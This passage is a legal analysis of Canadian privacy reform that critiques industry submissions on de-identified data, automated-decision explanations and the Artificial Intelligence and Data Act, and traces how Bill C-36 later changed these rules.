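Her example is data pooling. In some industries, including health care, competitors send data to an independent analytics firm, which combines it and sells reports on the whole market. The firm can do this with anonymized data, but de-identified data keeps more detail and supports better analysis. The brief argues that section 21 would have ruled out pooling de-identified data and left each company with only its own data to analyze. A large company might manage with that, but a small one has too few customers to learn much from their data and would fall further behind.

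The argument about smaller firms is persuasive, though the brief gives no figures on how much they would lose. Pooling also increases the privacy risk, because combined records from several companies may identify a person whom no single company's records would. Recommendation 5 would also have met part of the need, since more data would have qualified as anonymized and companies could have pooled it freely.

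- **Recommendation 6:** Parliament should remove "internal" from section 21.

This deletion would probably not have achieved what Gratton wanted. Section 21 covered the *use* of data and did not mention disclosure, so a company would still have lacked clear permission to send its records to an analytics firm. The brief's discussion calls for a right to share, with contractual protections and possibly a privacy impact assessment, but the formal recommendation leaves these out.

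### Disclosure for socially beneficial purposes

Section 39 allowed an organization to disclose de-identified data without consent to government bodies, health care institutions, post-secondary institutions and public libraries in Canada. The purpose had to relate to health, public amenities or infrastructure, the environment, or something else specified by regulation.

Gratton objected mainly that section 39 would let companies give data to public bodies but not receive any or share it with each other. She saw no principled reason to favour public bodies, since companies also have data, skills and money that could serve the public. Her description of the permitted recipients was slightly too narrow. Section 39 also covered organizations mandated by law or government contract to carry out a socially beneficial purpose, and the government could add others by regulation.

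- **Recommendation 3:** Parliament should consider extending section 39 to disclosures to private organizations.
- **Recommendation 4:** If it did so, it should consider stronger oversight or security requirements.

The brief proposes two safeguards, contracts that limit how recipients use the data and a privacy impact assessment before disclosure. Gratton told INDU that companies could also be required to give the assessment to the Commissioner. CANON also supported the exception, but wanted notice to the Commissioner and a binding agreement with the recipient.

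These safeguards were needed even for the public bodies already on the list. Section 75 prohibited organizations from using de-identified data to identify someone, with exceptions such as testing their own security, and a knowing violation was an offence. But Lemire pointed out that recipients under section 39 might not be subject to the CPPA. A government department could have received de-identified data without being bound by section 75, while a company receiving the same data for commercial purposes would have been bound. Section 39 did not require a contract that would bind the department either. On this point, Gratton had a stronger case for treating public bodies and companies alike than the one she made.

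Therrien was more hesitant about business recipients. He called including them "not inconceivable" but urged care, and he considered legitimate interest the more natural basis for companies. He has a point, because the definition of a socially beneficial purpose was loose. An insurer might say that research into pricing its policies was "related to health". Gratton's safeguards would have controlled how a recipient handled data, but her recommendations did not tighten the definition.

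According to openparliament.ca, another witness opposed even the existing section, calling it a "pipeline of data" between industry and the public sector, and cited the Telus case. The case is a poor example if the Commissioner's office was right that the agency received no identifiable data, but it shows that people may object to a disclosure even when privacy law permits it.

### Three out of four

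Gratton did not tell INDU which three of her four proposals would bring Canada closer to European or Québec law.

Legitimate interest clearly counts, since she modelled her proposal on the GDPR, although her balancing test left out part of the European one. The change to anonymization also counts, because it would have brought the definition closer to both Law 25 and recital 26, even if it left out Québec's other restrictions.

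The two proposals on sharing are harder to trace to an existing model. Her brief cites no European or Québec model for extending section 39. At the hearing, she mentioned that Québec allows some exchanges after a risk assessment and the filing of an agreement. That description fits Québec's research exception, which lets a company disclose personal information without consent for study, research or statistics. The recipient can be private, but the assessment must conclude, among other things, that the public interest in the project outweighs its effect on privacy, and the agreement must go to the regulator before it takes effect.

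Québec's exception is a reasonable model for the research partnerships Gratton wanted under section 21, but less so for section 39, because that section also covered purposes other than research. Her count of three is therefore correct only if research sharing is the third and Canada had copied Québec's conditions along with its permission.

### Later developments and Bill C-36

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU) rewrote the definition on April 17, 2024. According to its minutes, members removed the reference to best practices and required instead that there be "no reasonably foreseeable risk in the circumstances" of identification. The amendment died with C-27, but Bill C-36 uses the same words. This wording sets a reasonableness standard, as Gratton wanted, but is closer to CANON's proposal than to hers.

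WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private Sector Privacy Law* (2026) calls this a substantial shift towards a contextual test. The test may still be stricter than Gratton's wording. The pharmacy chain in the example has measured its risk at 5%, so it would struggle to call that risk unforeseeable. It would have to argue that the risk is too small to count, and the bill sets no threshold.

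The new definition is also weak against re-identification techniques that emerge after data is released. It omits the duty to follow best practices, which officials had valued for keeping old datasets under review, and the words "at all times", which appear in Law 25 and Gratton's draft. In 2006, Netflix published film ratings without users' names, and researchers later identified some users by comparing the ratings with public reviews. One MP raised the case during the committee's debate, as openparliament.ca records. Under C-36, a company in Netflix's position could argue that nobody could have foreseen the technique when it released the data. A regulator could reply that the change to the data must be permanent, but the text could have been clearer.

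Québec specifies companies' obligations in more detail. Its anonymization regulation, which took effect in May 2024, requires supervision by a qualified person, an analysis of re-identification risk before and after anonymization, and periodic reassessment of the data. Companies must show that the risk is very low, but not that it is zero. The regulation confirms Gratton's reading of Law 25 and the Commissioner's point that the test comes with many procedural requirements.

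European law has also moved closer to her position. In September 2025 the EU Court of Justice decided a dispute over coded comments that the Single Resolution Board, an EU banking authority, had sent to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that pseudonymized data is not necessarily personal for every recipient, because a recipient without the key may have no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The Board still had to tell people in advance who might receive their data, since it could identify them itself. The GDPR might therefore not apply to an analytics firm's handling of data that is still personal for the companies supplying it.

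Bill C-36 states that de-identified personal information "does not cease to be personal information", so the act still applies to it. A Canadian analytics firm would probably have to show that the data was anonymized in its hands. WeirFoulds notes that organizations that de-identify data must now also consider the risk of identification when choosing their methods.

Gratton had less success with the research exceptions. Section 21 keeps the word "internal", and section 39 has no counterpart in the new bill. Section 35 of C-27, a separate exception for disclosing personal information for statistics or research, also seems to be gone. Companies that want to pool de-identified data might instead rely on the widened legitimate interest exception, if they can meet its conditions.

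## Automated decisions and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Two parts of Bill C-27 dealt with AI. The CPPA would have let people ask for an explanation when software helped make an important decision about them, and AIDA would have regulated those who build and run AI systems. Gratton's testimony covered the CPPA but not AIDA, so BLG's reading of AIDA comes from her colleagues.

### The right to an explanation

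Section 2 of the CPPA defined an automated decision system as any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The technology could use anything from simple rules or regression analysis to a neural network. An organization had two duties if it used such a system to make predictions, recommendations or decisions that could have a significant impact on people. It had to publish a general account of that use in plain language (section 62(2)(c)) and, on request, explain a particular result to the person concerned (section 63(3)). The explanation had to cover the personal information used, its source, and the main reasons and factors behind the result.

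Runa Angus, an official at the Department of Industry, told the House of Commons industry committee (INDU) that organizations using automated decision systems would "have to tell users that they're using them", according to openparliament.ca. The bill required less than that, because a general account in a privacy policy would have met the duty to disclose. Someone refused credit might never have read the policy or learned that software was involved, and so might never have asked for an explanation.

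Suppose a loan officer at a finance company uses scoring software that rates an applicant as high risk and recommends refusal. The officer reads the rest of the file and refuses the loan. The CPPA would have applied, because the software assisted the officer's judgment and the refusal could have a significant impact. The equivalent rule in Law 25 would not apply, because the officer made the decision and that rule covers only decisions based exclusively on automated processing.

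If the company let the software refuse applications by itself, both the CPPA and Québec's law would apply, and Québec's would give the applicant more protection. It would require the company to disclose the automated processing by the time it announced its decision, and to let the applicant submit observations to an employee who could review the decision. The CPPA covered more decisions but did not provide for such a review.

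In their closing remarks, outside their six numbered recommendations, Gratton and colleagues asked Parliament to limit the definition to fully automated systems, for consistency with Québec and other privacy laws. The same request appears in BLG's January 2023 article on industry concerns, along with a warning that organizations might have to explain large numbers of everyday decisions that employees make with common tools, such as accounting software or programs that search documents for a lawsuit. François Joli-Coeur, a BLG partner who leads the firm's AI group, repeated the point in a personal capacity to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on November 9, 2023. He stressed the burden of identifying every decision-support system in an organization.

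A company must know which tools it uses before it can describe them, which is a real burden, but the requirement of a significant impact would have excluded most uses of accounting software. Limiting the rule to full automation would also have let companies easily avoid it by paying someone to approve each recommendation. An applicant needs an explanation just as much when the officer nearly always follows the score.

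The government made a related argument when it proposed amendments to AIDA. In a guide to the proposals, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) wrote that systems that "feed into determinations" about services can discriminate if nobody monitors them.

European law soon became a weaker precedent for the narrow definition. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The loan officer's software might therefore fall under the GDPR's rule even though a person made the final decision. The CPPA's text was also firmer than the GDPR's on explaining decisions. The GDPR requires "meaningful information about the logic involved", but it mentions an explanation of the decision reached only in a recital, which is not binding (Sookman, 2022,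 *CPPA problems and criticisms automated decision making*).

BLG's article pointed out that the CPPA let organizations refuse vexatious or bad-faith requests to erase data, but not such requests for an explanation. The GDPR allows them to refuse any request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive. A similar exception for explanation requests would have done little harm to genuine applicants if organizations had to prove that it applied, as they must under the GDPR.

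Bill C-36 still covers technology that assists human judgment (Blaney McMurtry, 2026), so Gratton did not get the change she wanted. Organizations must still disclose their use of automated systems, according to DLA Piper (2026). The right to an explanation now depends on a "legal or similarly significant effect", which Gowling WLG considers a higher threshold than the CPPA's. The wording resembles the GDPR's, and a refusal of credit would probably meet the threshold.

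The bill also lets people make written representations to an employee who can review the decision. The applicant refused by the loan officer would therefore have a right that Law 25 grants only when no human is involved in the decision.

### AIDA as tabled

In June 2022, Max Jarvie, George Wray, Simon Du Perron and Daniel-Nicolas El Khoury analysed the tabled text in BLG's *Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*. AIDA applied to any "person responsible" for an AI system, meaning anyone who designed, developed or made available the system, or managed its operation, in the course of international or interprovincial trade. Federal government institutions were exempt.

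If a Toronto company had built software that ranks job applicants and sold it to a retailer in Alberta, both companies would have been responsible for the software. Section 7 would have required each company to assess whether it was a high-impact system and to record its reasons.

Section 8 of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have required those responsible for a high-impact system to set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm and biased output. Harm meant physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. Output was biased if it disadvantaged someone, without justification, on a ground prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as age or sex. Section 9 would have required those responsible to monitor whether they were complying with the measures and whether the measures worked.

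Section 11 required the developer to publish a plain-language description of the software's intended use and output, and the retailer to publish a description of its actual use and output. Each also had to describe its mitigation measures. BLG thought this might discourage misuse, since anyone could compare the two descriptions.

Section 12 required a responsible person to notify the minister as soon as feasible if use of the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. The definition of harm did not include biased output. If the retailer discovered that the software ranked applicants over 50 lower, it would have had to report this only if the ranking also caused, or was likely to cause, material harm, such as lost income.

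The minister could order companies to hand over records, undergo an audit, fix problems an auditor found, or publish information about their compliance, though not confidential business information. The minister could also order them to stop using or supplying a high-impact system that created a serious risk of imminent harm. These orders had the force of court orders once filed with the Federal Court. The minister could delegate every power except making regulations, and could appoint a senior official in the minister's department as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner.

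Breaching any of the duties in sections 6 to 12 was an offence, with a maximum fine of C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was higher. A company could defend itself by proving due diligence. AIDA set a higher maximum, C$25 million or 5%, for more serious conduct:

- using personal information to develop or run an AI system while knowing or believing that it came from an offence
- supplying a system, without lawful excuse, while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm or being reckless about this, if the harm then occurred
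- supplying a system with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss, if the loss then occurred

Regulations could have added administrative penalties, which would not have required a prosecution.

### What BLG made of it

BLG pointed out that AIDA created no new individual rights. A rejected job applicant could not have used it to demand anything from the developer or the retailer, and would have had to rely on other laws, such as human rights legislation. The CPPA's right to an explanation would not have helped, because the CPPA covered job applicants only at federally regulated businesses, such as banks and airlines. AIDA also did not ban any specific practice, unlike the EU's 2021 proposal for an AI law.

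BLG wrote that the definition of an AI system "risks being overbroad". The definition listed machine learning, neural networks and genetic algorithms, but also "another technique", and it covered any system that used one of these to process data about human activities and "generate content". Read literally, it might have included a spreadsheet formula that flags customers who pay late. Such a formula would almost certainly not have been high-impact, but its maker would still have had to assess whether it was and record the reasons.

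AIDA left the definition of "high-impact" to regulations, so businesses could not tell from the statute whether its main duties would apply to them. BLG guessed that the government might borrow criteria from its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which federal departments already follow. The directive's criteria include effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems.

AIDA's requirements were particularly uncertain for open-source developers, who usually publish their software free of charge and take no responsibility for what others do with it. AIDA might have required them to monitor the risks of systems that other people had downloaded. BLG advised developers who released models for high-impact systems to assume that they had to publish a description.

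BLG thought the duties on developers and data providers might have "an unintended chilling effect on development and innovation". It presented this as a general impression and gave no evidence on costs.

Section 6 would have required anyone using or supplying anonymized data for AI to set up measures governing how they anonymized and managed it, even if the system was not high-impact. BLG suggested that a trained model might count as anonymized data, because it keeps only a "statistical residue" of the records used to train it. Researchers have nonetheless recovered personal information from some models. In a model inversion attack, someone uses a model's outputs to reconstruct training data. A membership inference attack reveals whether a particular person's record was in that data. On BLG's reading, section 6 might have required developers to guard against both.

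The concern about leaks is sound, but the legal argument has a problem. BLG assumed that AIDA would borrow the CPPA's definition of anonymized data, which as tabled required that identification be impossible "by any means". A model that leaked personal information would have failed that test, so the CPPA, with its much heavier obligations, might have applied instead. Joli-Coeur later asked Parliament to have AIDA refer to the CPPA's definition so that the two acts would be consistent. That would have settled what "anonymized" meant in AIDA, but not whether a trained model met the definition.

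BLG concluded that "the chances that AIDA becomes law are good", reasoning that governments worldwide wanted to regulate AI and that AIDA was in the same bill as a privacy reform widely seen as overdue. It cautioned that the bill might change in committee. The bill did not pass, so neither AIDA nor the privacy reform became law.

### Filling in the definition of "high-impact"

The government first responded to complaints about vagueness with a companion document in March 2023. It listed factors for deciding whether a system was high-impact, including the severity of possible harm, the scale of use, whether people could opt out, and whether another law already dealt with the risk. It also named four types of system of particular interest: those that screen people for jobs or services, biometric systems, systems that influence behaviour on a large scale, and those critical to health and safety.

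The government's companion document also assured open-source developers that publishing a model for others to build on would not count as making an AI system available, although publishing a fully functioning high-impact system would. BLG's *The AIDA companion document* called this distinction potentially "indeterminate", citing the image generator Stable Diffusion, which people can use as it is or adapt with their own data. BLG also noted that nobody had explained what would happen if a developer and its customer disagreed about whether a system was high-impact. The government did not expect AIDA to take effect before 2025, which would leave time to write regulations, and its companion document had no legal force in the meantime.

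On October 3, 2023, Champagne wrote to INDU with an outline of proposed amendments to AIDA. Hemmadi (2023) reported in *Champagne pledges to spell out types of AI applications* that the high-impact rules would cover tools used in health care, policing, justice, employment, content moderation and search. Gowling WLG reported that the government could change this list by regulation and that the amendments would remove the self-assessment in section 7. Champagne also proposed separate rules for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. He acknowledged that AIDA could treat these systems as high-impact, but stakeholders had argued that they needed their own rules (Mondaq, *Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry of Canada releases proposed amendments*).

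Champagne sent the full text on November 28. A system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell into any of seven classes:

1. decisions about employment, including hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal
2. decisions about whether to provide someone with a service, what kind, at what cost and with what priority
3. biometric identification without consent, or the use of biometrics to assess behaviour or state of mind
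4. moderating or ranking content on online platforms
5. health care and emergency services, except medical devices that other law already covers
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the parties before them
7. assistance to police and other peace officers in law enforcement

The job-ranking software would fall into the first class and the loan officer's scoring software into the second, whether or not a person made the final decision.

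The amendments would also have replaced the broad category of "person responsible" with separate duties for those who supply models, supply complete systems or operate them. This would have helped developers who feared liability for what their customers did. But it would also have imposed duties on suppliers of models meant for high-impact systems, whom the companion document had seemed to exempt. An open-source developer would again have had to ask whether a free release took place "in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce".

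Before releasing a general-purpose system, a company would have had to assess its foreseeable uses, test its safeguards and have a qualified third party check its compliance. If the system generated text, images, audio or video, the company would have had to make "best efforts" to let the public identify it as AI-generated, with free software if necessary. Any AI system, high-impact or not, that people might mistake for a human would have had to disclose promptly that it was AI.

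Joli-Coeur testified between the two letters, so he was responding to the October outline. He praised AIDA's flexibility but wanted its key concepts in the statute. He thought a list of classes alone could capture too many moderate-risk systems, so he proposed combining it with a test of actual risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. He opposed separate rules for general-purpose systems because he thought such rules could make the act obsolete sooner. He preferred to regulate a general-purpose system only if it met the high-impact criteria.

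The November text only partly addressed his first concern. The government said a low-risk use within a class would need little mitigation, but the supplier would still have had to prepare a manual, keep records and maintain an accountability framework. His proposed test would have spared some of these suppliers that work but led to more disputes over which systems were high-impact.

His approach to general-purpose systems has a gap. The November definition of "high-impact" depended on intended use, and a chatbot's developer may have no particular use in mind. Without separate rules, or a test based on foreseeable use, the main duties might not have applied to a widely used chatbot. But the government's definition of a general-purpose system had no threshold for size or risk, so the same requirements could have applied to a small firm's modest model as to ChatGPT.

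### Whether to pass a skeletal law

The amendments specified which systems were high-impact more clearly than what their makers had to do. In *Analyzing AIDA 2.0*, Sookman (2023) objected that the key obligations still depended on regulations and that Parliament had set no principles to guide those regulations. The text supports his first point, since many of the duties had to be carried out "in accordance with the regulations".

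Sookman also complained that the Commissioner would still not be independent of the department. The November text would have let the Commissioner conduct audits and refuse the minister's request for one if the minister lacked reasonable grounds. But the Commissioner would have remained an official of a department that also promotes the industry, and the minister would have kept the power to order remedies. Jarvie, who had co-written BLG's 2022 analysis and was by then at another law firm, told INDU that an independent regulator would help offset the lack of parliamentary oversight.

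Civil-society groups wanted either the House to split AIDA from the privacy reform or the government to redraft it. The consultation record partly supported their case. Champagne cited more than 300 meetings about the bill, but the Conservative MP Bernard Généreux understood that these took place after Champagne had tabled it. Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who testified alongside Joli-Coeur, accepted that the privacy part had received substantially more consultation than AIDA. She declined to say whether the House should separate the two, but noted that AI systems depend on the data that privacy law governs.

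Fraser, who had testified with Gratton, doubted that AIDA was constitutional. BLG had said the act rested on Parliament's power over trade and commerce, which in principle left AI use within a single province to that province. But BLG expected AIDA to cover nearly all AI in Canada, because few systems stay within one province. A challenger could have argued that a law this broad regulated ordinary business activity, which is mostly a provincial matter. The government could have replied that provinces cannot effectively regulate software that crosses their borders, but no court had to decide the question.

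Therrien, by contrast, defended a skeletal law. He had objected to the CPPA letting companies define their own purposes, but under AIDA the government would fill the gaps. In his November letter, Champagne argued for speed, warning that without AIDA, AI systems would stay unregulated "for many more years". Regulations are also easier to update than statutes. But a minister can fill in a skeletal law badly or not at all, and AIDA gave Parliament little control over the result.

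### After AIDA

WeirFoulds describes AI regulation as "unbundled" from privacy reform in Bill C-36, which has no counterpart to AIDA. The critics who wanted to separate the two had also asked for a redrafted AI law, but none came with the new privacy bill. The government had proposed no successor to AIDA by the summer of 2026, and it is uncertain whether one followed in the autumn.

The government presents Bill C-36 as a cornerstone of its national AI strategy, "AI for All". The Canadian Civil Liberties Association's statement *Proposed Bill C-36 Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* criticizes the bill for failing to address well-documented AI harms. The right to an explanation would help people only after a system had produced a result about them. The bill has no equivalent to AIDA's requirement that those responsible for a high-impact system look for and reduce the risk of bias.
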